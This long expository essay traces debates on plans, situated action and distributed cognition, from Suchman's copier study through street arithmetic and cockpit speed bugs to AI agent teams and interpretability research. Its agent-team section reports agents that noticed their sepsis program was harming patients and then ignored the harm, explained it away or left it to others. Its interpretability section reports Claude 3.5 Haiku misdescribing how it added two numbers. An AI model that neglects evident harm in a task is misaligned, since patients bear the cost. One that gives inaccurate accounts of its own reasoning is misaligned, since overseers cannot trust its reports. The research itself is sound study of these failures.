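Xerox, where Suchman worked, had received reports from the field that users found one of its large photocopiers too complicated, which puzzled the designers. Suchman spent about twenty hours in offices watching people use the machine for the first time. They were plainly confused, but she was just as confused, and she decided she needed video recordings to find out why.

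For the main study she used the same copier with a computerised help system attached. The system asked users about their originals and the copies they wanted, used their answers to select a plan for the job, and displayed the plan on a screen a step or two at a time. Sensors detected some of what users did, such as opening a cover or putting paper in a tray, and the program recorded their choices on the screen. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was carrying out the plan, and that each change the sensors detected would therefore show how far the user had got.

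The program checked the last step first, and if something that step required was missing, it went back to the earlier step that would supply it. This worked well for two users who had to repeat a job at a reduced size. Their document was already on the glass and the cover was shut, so the program skipped the instructions for placing the document and closing the cover and went straight to the one for starting. One user had predicted that a start button would appear, because it had appeared the time before. She was right, but the program had no record of the time before and had checked only the present state of the machine.

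All the users were new to the system, and many worked in pairs. Suchman gave them jobs she had seen cause trouble in real offices and then left them alone. Two people working together have to tell each other what they think is going on, so the pairs gave a running commentary without being asked.

She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first shows what the users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second shows the few actions it could detect. The third shows what the machine did that the users could see, and the fourth gives the designers' reason for that response.

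### Four copies of page one

In one session, two users wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The screen displayed an instruction to put all the pages into the automatic feeder together. The users showed no sign of reading it. Suchman infers that they thought they already knew what to do, because earlier copiers took one page at a time. The table condenses her transcript.

| What the machine could not detect | What it could detect | What the users could see | The designers' reason |
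|---|---|---|---|
| The users have more pages to copy | A document goes into the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The originals are loaded |
| One user looks for the button on the copier, and her partner points to it on the screen | Someone selects Start | Four copies, and an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| "So it made four of the first?" She looks at the screen and says "Okay" | Nothing | No change | None needed |
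| She wants to make room for page two | The document leaves the feeder | An instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out |
| She asks if the screen says to put the next page in yet | A document goes into the feeder | The instruction to remove the originals again | The feeder must be empty before the job can end |
| She says she has moved the original and put in the second page | Nothing | No change | The feeder is still not empty |

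At this point the user thinks she has done her part and is waiting for copies of page two, but the program will do nothing more until someone empties the feeder.

The two middle columns show no sign of a mistake until the end. One sheet in the feeder counts as "all" the originals if the document is one page long, and the sensors could not detect how many pages the users had. The announcement that the copies had been made also fitted both versions of events, since four copies of page one did exist. The mistake in the first row therefore went unnoticed until the last, when its source was hard to find, a kind of trouble Suchman calls a garden path.

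The mistake is easy to spot in the first column. Anyone who knew the copier and heard the user ask whether it had made four of the first would have told her to put in the whole document. Her intention was clear from her question and the pages she was holding, so recognising it did not require access to her mind, but the machine could not hear the question or see the pages.

A pair of users can also see a fault where there is none. Two users wanted five copies of a bound document but got one, because the machine first had to make an unbound master copy to feed through. They thought something had gone wrong and asked each other what to do. The program was running as designed, and the screen went on displaying the next step.

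Other pairs went wrong because they interpreted the screen as they would a person's replies. When the instructions said to slide a cover shut, one pair pushed down the whole unit that contained the cover. This put the machine back into an earlier state, and the screen returned to the instruction for opening the unit. One of the pair remarked that she hadn't slid anything, only banged it down, but her partner took the change of screen to mean that they must have done it correctly. People giving instructions rarely go back a step without mentioning that something is wrong, so the pair had no reason to expect a loop.

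Some users worked out what the machine was responding to. One pair had already made their master copy but could not get past the instructions for making it. They opened and closed the unit, hoping the machine would "think we're done". This didn't work, but Suchman notes that it would have if they had used the small cover inside the unit.

### Plans as resources

Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources, but that plans do not determine what people do. The plan in the help system did determine what the program did, but users had to work out what each instruction meant by looking at the machine. Sometimes they understood it only after trying something and seeing the result.

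She illustrates the gap with a shopping list. A man's list of items such as bacon and butter specifies what he should buy, but not which aisle to try first or how to choose between brands. She also compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will be able to see it. Vagueness is useful in plans for the same reason, and she thinks cognitive scientists were wrong to treat it as a defect to fix by adding detail.

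When people use a plan afterwards to describe what they did, they leave out much of the work. If a dish turns out well, the cook can say she followed the recipe, though she did many things that aren't in it.

In the book that grew out of the study, Suchman gives the example of a canoeist at the top of some rapids. The canoeist may plan a course down the river, but once in the rapids will abandon the plan and rely on skill. This is a bolder claim than the one about maps, since a traveller who looks at the landscape does not usually abandon the map.

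### Vera and Simon's case for symbols

Vera and Simon challenged the canoe example in their 1993 reply to Suchman and others in the journal *Cognitive Science*. They divide work on situated action into two forms. In the "hard" form, researchers study how people interact with one another and with machines in their full setting, as Suchman did. In the "soft" form, researchers build programs and robots meant to manage with little planning or internal representation.

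Vera and Simon do not object to studying how people really use computers, which they call complementary to the psychologist's study of how people think. But they reject the further claim that symbolic theories cannot explain such behaviour.

Vera and Simon reply to Suchman's canoe example that anyone likely to abandon the plan would be foolish to enter the rapids. They see a good plan as a strategy that makes each action depend on what is happening at the time, not a fixed list of strokes. The canoeist follows the main current, steers round any rock that appears, and then returns to the planned route. Similarly, a chess master may look many moves ahead to choose one move, then think again after the opponent replies. Vera and Simon acknowledge in a footnote that Suchman lets the plan determine where the canoeist starts, but they find her discussion contradictory.

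They then take on the soft form with a puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. Several disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. One program solves the puzzle by keeping a list of goals in memory and hardly needs to look at the disks. Another keeps no such list, and goes through these steps before each move:

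1. Find the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg, and aim to move it there.
2. If it is free to move, move it.
3. If not, find the largest disk in its way, and aim to move that disk to the remaining peg.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a disk can move, then begin again at step 1.

With three disks on peg A and C as the target, the program first sets the goal of moving the large disk to C. The middle disk is in the way, so it sets the goal of moving that disk to B. The small disk is in the way of the middle one, so the program moves the small disk to C and then checks the pegs again. If somebody rearranges the disks between checks, it carries on from the new position, which the program with the list could not do. The second program therefore acts in the situated way that the critics admire, even though it is made entirely of symbols.

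Vera and Simon also find symbols in the critics' own examples. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi works with descriptions such as "the bee that is chasing me", which can apply to different bees at different moments. Agre and Chapman thought that such descriptions were not symbols in the traditional sense, because they are not tied to particular objects. Vera and Simon point out that by that standard, "she" and "that block" would not be symbols either.

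Rodney Brooks's robots, which wandered around offices without a central model of them, are a harder case. Their lowest layer of control turned sonar readings into a rough map every second and steered away from nearby objects. Vera and Simon count this as symbolic too because, they argue, the robot converts what it senses into patterns and uses them to choose a movement. They also doubt that the approach would extend to more difficult tasks. They prefer the example of Navlab, a driverless vehicle in which a neural network kept the vehicle on the road while a separate planner with a map decided where to turn.

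### The replies

In *Situated Action: A Neuropsychological Interpretation*, the computer scientist Clancey (1993) argues that this use of "symbol system" is too broad, because if Brooks's robots are symbol systems, then so are vending machines, cats and people. A term that covers all of these cannot explain why people can do things that vending machines can't, and it is little help in designing better robots.

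Clancey's main charge is that Vera and Simon confuse two things called symbols. Words on a page are symbols for the person who reads them. Vera and Simon also say that DNA contains symbols, but it is biologists who interpret DNA, by matching sequences to traits, not the organisms that carry it. In the same way, Clancey argues, a psychologist can write down the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn left" and predict what a driver will do without having found that rule in the driver's brain. He accepts that such models are useful descriptions but denies that they are the mechanism.

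Like Coulter's point about the cyclist's formula, this does not rule out something like a symbol in the brain. A stretch of DNA affects which proteins a cell makes whether or not a biologist has read it. Vera and Simon need symbols to have only that kind of causal role, since they say repeatedly that people are unaware of most of their symbols. Clancey proposes instead that groups of brain cells organise themselves anew in every action, so that perceiving and moving shape each other with no stored description between them. Following the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, he presents this as a set of highly simplified hypotheses.

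James Greeno, a psychologist who studied learning, replied with Joyce Moore in the same issue. They granted that symbols matter in much of what people do. The open question for them was whether thinking with symbols is a special case of situated activity or the reverse. In these terms, the dispute is about where a theory should begin, and a single experiment is unlikely to settle it.

Suchman's study contains the best reply to the point about strategies. A person following a strategy knows what to do in given conditions, but still has to recognise when those conditions hold. The copier's program was a strategy in this sense, since it checked the state of the machine before choosing each instruction. It failed because its sensors could not distinguish a one-page document in the feeder from the first page of a longer one.

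### Does the study refute inner planning?

The study refutes one version of the planning model, in which a plan specifies an action in full and an observer can infer the plan from a few of its effects. Vera and Simon do not defend that version. They define plans as strategies that respond to circumstances, and so accept much of what Suchman argued about plans, but not her view that plans play little part in producing what people do.

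The study does not refute the idea that inner plans help to cause behaviour, and the breakdown with the four copies is rather good evidence for it. The user expected to copy one page at a time. She took out the first page and had the second ready before getting any instruction to do so, and she looked at the screen only to check when to put the second page in. Suchman herself explains this by "the strength" of the user's conception of what was going on. A cognitive psychologist would call that conception a mistaken plan.

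We cannot tell from the tapes how much this expectation contributed, because Suchman did not set out to vary it. An experimenter could tell half the users in advance that the feeder takes a whole document. If those users loaded all their pages and the others did not, the expectation would be a cause of the trouble. The experimenter could also change only the screen, so that it reported four copies of a one-page document. If users then noticed their mistake at once, that would support Suchman's view that much depends on what people can find in front of them as they act. Both results could easily occur.

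How much people plan may also change with practice. Vera and Simon report that many newcomers to the Tower of Hanoi decide each move by looking at the disks, but tend to plan the movement of whole stacks as they improve. Drivers seem to plan less with practice, and stop thinking about the steering wheel once they have learned to use it.

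## How much of the work the setting does

If people rely on their surroundings as heavily as Suchman thought, the same person should do a task well in one place and badly in another. Researchers have tested this mostly with arithmetic, because a sum has the same answer at a market stall and a school desk.

### Street vendors and shoppers

*Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied four boys and a girl who sold goods in Recife, Brazil. The children were aged 9 to 15 and had one to eight years of schooling. A researcher posing as a customer asked each child what various purchases would cost and how much change was due. Within a week, the same researcher gave the child a formal test based on the same problems, with pencil and paper available.

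At the stalls, the children got 98.2% of 63 questions right. On the formal test, they got 73.7% of the word problems right but only 36.8% of the sums given without a context. The formal test always came second, so any benefit from practice should have raised the formal test scores.

A 12-year-old boy sold coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted four, he said that three would be 105, added 30 to make 135, and then reached 140. On the formal test he multiplied 35 by 4 on paper and wrote 200. He had multiplied 4 by 5 to get 20, carried the 2, added it to the 3 to make 5, and multiplied that by 4. People can add the carried digit first in column addition, but here he should have added it after multiplying the 3. Carraher and colleagues found that the children often mixed up the two routines in this way.

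Jean Lave and her colleagues found a similar gap among adults in the Adult Math Project in California. They accompanied shoppers round supermarkets, noted their calculations, and later gave them an arithmetic test. The shoppers were right about 98% of the time in the supermarket and 59% of the time on the test. Those with more schooling did better on the test but not in the supermarket. This comparison is looser than the one in Recife, because shoppers could choose which calculations to attempt and give up on awkward ones.

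The project also followed people on a diet. One man was allowed three-quarters of two-thirds of a cup of cottage cheese, which is half a cup, but he never worked that out. He filled a measuring cup two-thirds full, tipped the cheese onto a board, patted it into a circle, marked a cross on it and took away one quarter.

### Working children and schoolchildren in India

Five children are too few to establish much. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 schoolchildren who did not. Undercover buyers asked the working children for unusual quantities, so that memorised prices would not help. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, a total of 37 rupees, and pay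 with a 200-rupee note.

In Kolkata, at least 95% of the children got the right total by their second try, but only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number on a standard school test. In Delhi, the researchers also tested schoolchildren, using a pretend market with plastic goods and money.

| Task in Delhi | Working children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real for the working children and pretend for the others | 96–99% | 51–69% |
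| Imaginary sales described by an interviewer, paper allowed | 61–96% | 94–98% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed (later study) | 45% | 59% |
| Word problem about a market, no paper (later study) | 36% | 1% |

The schoolchildren in the pretend market could use paper and take as long as they liked. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a time limit and no paper, only 10% gave the right change. The researchers scored both groups in Delhi slightly generously, accepting prices a few rupees off if the child had rounded them as shopkeepers do.

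In the word problem, a boy called Vishal takes 200 rupees to the market. Peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90, and he buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes. The task is to work out how much money he has left. The table shows the solution first with the kind of shortcuts that vendors use, and then with the methods taught in school.

| Step | At the stall | On paper |
|---|---|---|
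| Peas | Half a kilo is 50, and 50 grams less takes off 5, so 45 | 450 × 100 = 45,000, and 45,000 ÷ 1,000 = 45 |
| Tomatoes | At 100 a kilo they would be 20, and a tenth less is 18 | 200 × 90 = 18,000, and 18,000 ÷ 1,000 = 18 |
| Total | 45 and 10 is 55, and 8 more is 63 | 5 + 8 = 13, write 3 and carry 1, then 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so 63 |
| Change | 7 makes 70, 30 makes 100 and 100 makes 200, so 137 | 200 − 63, borrowing twice, so 137 |

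Every number in the stall column is a sum of money or a weight, so a vendor would notice if the peas came to 450 rupees, but the 45,000 in the paper column is not the price of anything. Many working children described short cuts of this kind, such as turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus another 43. Many schoolchildren worked out 24 × 8 by writing 24 eight times and adding, or by counting tally marks, methods that are far too slow when customers are queuing.

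Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference in either group. Encouraging the working children lowered their stress but did not improve their subtraction. Reading was not the obstacle either, since in Kolkata only 3% could solve a similar division problem when they heard it. The comparison between the two groups is less secure, because the schoolchildren were on average a grade ahead and the children had not been randomly assigned to work.

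### Limited transfer, or a skill that belongs to the setting?

Lave concluded that comparing prices in a shop and sitting a test are different activities, each shaped by its setting, rather than two uses of a single arithmetic skill that people carry from place to place.

John Anderson, Lynne Reder and Herbert Simon defended the cognitivist view in *Situated Learning and Education* (1996). They argued that such findings show at most that skills practised in daily life may fail to carry over to school, not that school arithmetic is useless to a shopper. They held that people learn procedures, and that a procedure transfers to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share steps and the learner sees that it applies. They cited an experiment published in 1908 in which children threw darts at a target under water. Children who had learned how water bends light did no better than the others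 at first, but adapted much more easily when the experimenters changed the depth.

Both accounts predict that vendors will do worse on a school test, so their lower scores don't favour either one. A better experiment would vary the place and the form of the question separately. If a vendor has learned a procedure that certain questions bring to mind, he should price four coconuts as well in a quiet room as at his stall, and should still struggle with a written 35 × 4 at the stall between customers. If his skill depends on the stall itself, he should do worse away from it even when the question stays the same, and worse at the stall if an experimenter hides the goods or tells the customer not to react.

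The Indian research partly carries out this experiment, and its results favour learned procedures. When an interviewer described a hypothetical sale of the child's own goods at the usual price, 96% of working children in Delhi found the amount due. With a new price, 88% did. Success fell to 61% for two goods sold in unfamiliar units, but those problems also had more steps. The proportion of children using pen and paper rose from 4% to 41% across these problems, and it reached 58% for sums with no context. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a school-like question prompts working children to use school methods they have never properly mastered.

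Some transfer also occurs. The schoolchildren solved nearly all the imaginary sales problems when they had paper and time. Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* found that Brazilian children who sold sweets used street methods on school problems, and that those with schooling made limited use of school methods in selling. But telling the working children in Delhi to think of a sum as a market problem did not help. If Anderson, Reder and Simon are right, longer practice at connecting sums with market problems should help. Banerjee and colleagues report that alternating intuitive and symbolic number games produced lasting gains in both kinds of mathematics in two trials with younger children in Delhi.

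None of these studies removed the goods or the customer's reactions during a real sale, so they do not show how much either contributes. The man with the cottage cheese is a harder case for Anderson, Reder and Simon. He had learned how to cut things into quarters, but his method could not have produced an answer without the cheese and the board.

### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins proposed a compromise, known as distributed cognition, in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). He kept the cognitive scientist's idea of computation, in which a system forms and transforms representations, but applied it to a crew and its instruments together.

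An airliner's wings are designed for fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend panels called slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing. If the plane slows too much before they do so, it may stall and drop, but extending the panels at too high a speed strains them. The right speeds depend on the plane's weight, so they change from flight to flight. On the MD-80, a mid-sized jet, the crew handle this as follows:

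1. Some 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. Suppose it is 121,600 pounds.
2. This pilot opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds and props it up where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum speed for each wing setting, such as 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 with the slats out, and a landing speed of 128.
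3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud. Both pilots slide small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rims of their airspeed dials.
4. As the plane slows, the needle on the dial nears a bug, and the pilot flying calls out the next wing setting by name.
5. The other pilot checks the speed and moves a handle to the label with that name.

The pilots can thus get from a weight to a series of wing settings without calculating a speed or having to remember one for half an hour. Choosing the card for the right weight also selects the right speeds, because the card shows both. Once the bugs are set, the pilots can look at whether the needle is near a marker instead of comparing numbers. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying has to report any speed more than five knots off target. The orange bug is about ten knots wide at its base, so that pilot can check whether the needle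 points to any part of it. The engineers had chosen that width for a different reason, to make the bug easy to see without hiding too many marks on the dial.

Hutchins calls this process a memory because the crew create a record, keep it and use it later. He objects to calling the bugs memory aids because they make the pilots' task easier without improving the pilots' own memories. He could watch most of the representations being made and used, whereas Vera and Simon had to infer the symbols in a person's brain. In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, he accuses cognitive science of a "fundamental category error", much as Ryle had accused Descartes's followers. In his view, cognitive scientists credited the inside of a person's head with abilities that people have only when they interact with the things and people around them.

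Pilots still do some of the work in their heads. They have to remember a speed between reading the card and moving the bug, and they sometimes swap two digits. Hutchins had observed over 100 flights, but the procedure he describes is a stylised version of the one in an airline's manual. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argues that his account falls short of describing the cockpit as a system.

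### Mechanisms that extend beyond one person

Craver wrote in 2007 that the skin is not a useful boundary for many cognitive mechanisms. David Kaplan proposed in 2012 using mutual manipulability, Craver's two-way test for components, to determine where each mechanism ends.

The speed bugs pass this test. If someone slides a bug ten knots too low, the crew will probably extend the flaps too late. If the plane is heavier, the crew will set the bugs higher. The operations manual has a backup table of the same speeds. Changing a number in that table would have no effect as long as the crew used the cards, so the table isn't a component on an ordinary flight.

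The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object to extending cognition in this way, arguing that an object does not become part of a person's thinking just by affecting it. Craver's test requires more than a one-way effect, but its result also depends on what is being explained. The bugs are part of the mechanism that matches the wings to the speed, but not of the one that lets a pilot hold "152" in mind for three seconds. A psychologist can study the pilot's memory and an airline can study the whole cockpit, but neither will have found a single correct boundary of cognition.

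Ethnomethodologists have a different complaint. Graham Button, who had criticised attempts to program the rules of conversation, argued in *Against 'Distributed Cognition'* (2008) that Hutchins had kept the traditional cognitivist picture and only extended it to a workplace. Pilots set bugs, call for flaps and check each other's dials. A cognitive scientist might describe this as "transforming a representation", but the pilots can land the plane without that description. It may also leave out what makes their actions checks. When a captain says "Set on the left and cross-checked", he commits himself to having looked, and the first officer can call him to account if he said it out of habit without looking.

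Hutchins could answer that his description captures part of this difference, since what the captain says depends on where the bug is only in a real check, not in an empty recital. He could add that thinking about information helps explain how a crew might notice that they had picked the wrong speed card, because the weight is printed on the card and the card normally sits a few inches below the weight display. The computational description could therefore still be true, but Button's objection shows that it cannot replace knowing what pilots owe one another, because the flow of information alone doesn't make an omitted check a failure of duty.

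### Teams of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in a loop, using tools such as a file editor. All the agents in a team can run on the same model, so researchers can change how the work is organised without changing the model's weights.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a team of agents and to a single agent, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the basic team, a project manager divided the job into eight parts, and eight coders did one part each without being able to message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

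In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient. No program could meet both goals, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them required treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445, but the budget allowed treatment for no more than 14. The safety score was the proportion of sepsis cases caught, so a program that treated everybody would have scored 100%.

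The team built on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, scored about 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. A second job was to recommend news articles when the most viewed ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that job, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of between 12 and 17 points.

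Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, social psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. They measured these behaviours separately from the safety score, so "diffusion of responsibility" does more than rename the gap. Teams did all three less often than single agents did. Some agents that noticed the harm ignored it, explained it away or said another agent should deal with it.

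Controlling for the three behaviours reduced the gap for the sepsis program from 24 points, averaged over the five models, to 4, so the behaviours accounted for 84% of it. For the news recommender, they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant.

They also tried changing the organisation:

| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team, sepsis (points) | Gain over the basic team, news (points) |
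|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for the team | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Combining a lead with a document worked best on both programs. In a further set of tasks that involved writing consulting proposals, the combination also worked best for Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on those tasks.

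The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so the evidence that organisation affected safety is strong, but the evidence about how it did so is weaker. They did not assign agents to test or not to test, so the 84% does not measure a causal effect. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final score, which may have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. The safety document did not lead to more testing, so it seems to have worked in another way. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own parts of the job.

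Mythos Preview caught fewer sepsis cases in a team than alone. Its weights were the same in both settings, so the way the work was organised explains the drop. But the same arrangement lowered Mythos Preview's result by 59 points and Sonnet 4.6's by only one, and organisation cannot explain that gap, which depends on some difference between the models.

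## Explaining a language model from its internals

To find out why working in a team harmed Mythos Preview so much more than Sonnet 4.6, researchers would have to compare the models' internals. They could use mechanistic interpretability, whose procedure is much like the new mechanists'. Researchers look for meaningful parts in a model's activations, trace which parts affect which, and alter some of them to check whether the output changes as predicted.

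### Finding features

Single neurons, the units of a network, are poor units for explaining a model because most of them respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more things than it has neurons, and so spreads each one over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many activations, rather than studying neurons one at a time.

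The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, each d is a pattern, and each z is the strength of that pattern. Training adjusts the patterns so that the sum comes close to x while nearly all the z's stay at zero. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 patterns for a model with 2,304 activations at each point, and aimed to have between 80 and 320 patterns active at a time.

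Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find, and the features come without names. To name one, researchers read the passages of text that activate it most strongly and look for what the passages have in common. Often they use another language model to do this.

### Activation patching

The standard way to find out which parts affect the output is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the same model:

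1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one component's activations with those stored in step 1.

If the model produces "Paris" in step 3, that component matters for naming the city. To measure how much it matters, let D be the score the model gives "Paris" minus the score it gives "Rome":

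share restored = (D in step 3 − D in step 2) / (D in step 1 − D in step 2)

Suppose D is 6 for the Eiffel Tower, −6 for the Colosseum and 3 in the patched run. Changing the landmark lowered D by 12, and the patch restored 9 of that, so the share is 9/12, or 0.75. A drop of 12 is realistic, since *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports averages of 10 to 13 for a task in which a model compares numbers. The share is negative if the component pushes the model away from the right answer.

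Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting Colosseum activations into the Eiffel Tower run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, and spoiling it tests whether it is necessary. If two components each carry the name of the city, restoring either one may be enough to produce "Paris", while spoiling only one may change nothing.

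The result also depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Some studies add random noise to the numbers that represent the landmark instead of swapping it for another. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they added noise, in line with an earlier claim that the model recalls facts in its early-middle layers, but the peak almost disappeared when they swapped landmarks. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use and so disrupts its usual mechanisms.

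### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for it in which 30 million features replace the neurons. For any prompt, they could draw a graph of which features raised or lowered which others as the substitute produced its answer. They pruned this graph and grouped related features by hand. The substitute only approximates Haiku, so they treated each graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself.

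Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". If this was right, replacing the Texas features with California ones should have changed the answer to "Sacramento", and it did.

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two main paths at once. One path uses features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other uses features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 to activate a feature for sums ending in 5. Haiku answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Like many people, it has memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, but it doesn't carry the 1.

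If the paths are separate, researchers should be able to disrupt one without the other. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact and Haiku answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as the graph predicted. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. The graph did not predict exactly which wrong digit would appear.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one example, Haiku had to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year of publication. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps Haiku add, because the researchers had first identified it in plain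 sums.

### Asking the model how it did it

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The researchers checked which features had produced the answer in this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

They attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and to add through weight adjustments that made correct answers more probable, but training did not require its explanations to match the way it adds.

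Haiku's reply is therefore poor evidence of how it added. The reply still justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps can see that 95 is right. People do something similar when they count out change and then write down a subtraction to settle an argument. Vera and Simon's caution about people's awareness of their own processes applies to a model's reports too. The example also shows that asking a system which rule it follows can mislead, because Haiku can state the school rule and gives the answer that rule requires, but calculates it differently.

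When a model writes out its working *before* it answers, the written steps may help to produce the answer, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. But Lindsey and colleagues warn that written reasoning often misrepresents what the model is computing.

Lindsey and colleagues also found what looks like a plan when Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". Suppressing those features and activating one for "green" changed the ending, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. Suchman and her opponents could not inspect a canoeist's plan in this way. In this couplet, at least, a representation of the goal existed before the action and helped to cause it. They found such features in only about half of the poems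 they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even if a graph passes its tests, other graphs may pass them too. Researchers have studied this problem in networks small enough to analyse thoroughly, many of which do clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 10 plus 3 is 1).

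In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two networks on sums of this kind, using a clock with 59 hours. They fixed the attention in one network and let the other learn its own. Both networks placed the numbers around a circle, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different algorithms to add them.

In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, as the hand of a clock does. In the "pizza" algorithm, it takes the point midway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints for 10 and 3, for 11 and 2, and for 12 and 1 all lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer 1 from the slice that the midpoint falls in. For numbers a and b, the score for a possible answer c is:

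- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With 12 hours, w is 30°. The extra factor in the pizza formula is 0.97 for 12 and 1 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the network should be less confident in its answer to 10 + 3. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, the factor is zero because the midpoint is the centre of the circle. A real network overcomes this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention and found that the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

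Their conclusion is now disputed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the same two trained networks and analysed the neurons in groups. They found the same disc-shaped arrangement in the supposed clock network as in the pizza network, and concluded that both use one algorithm and that the clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also fits a single, more abstract algorithm to both networks, but grants that they differ at a lower level. The scores that Zhong and colleagues measured do differ between the networks, so part of the dispute is about how similar two processes must be to count as the same algorithm, which Marr's three levels do not settle.

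The problem can also arise with a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with six hidden neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", which raises the question of which method this one uses.

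Researchers tested every possible circuit in a network by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the steps. This test was stricter because the network had to respond to interventions just as the algorithm would. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

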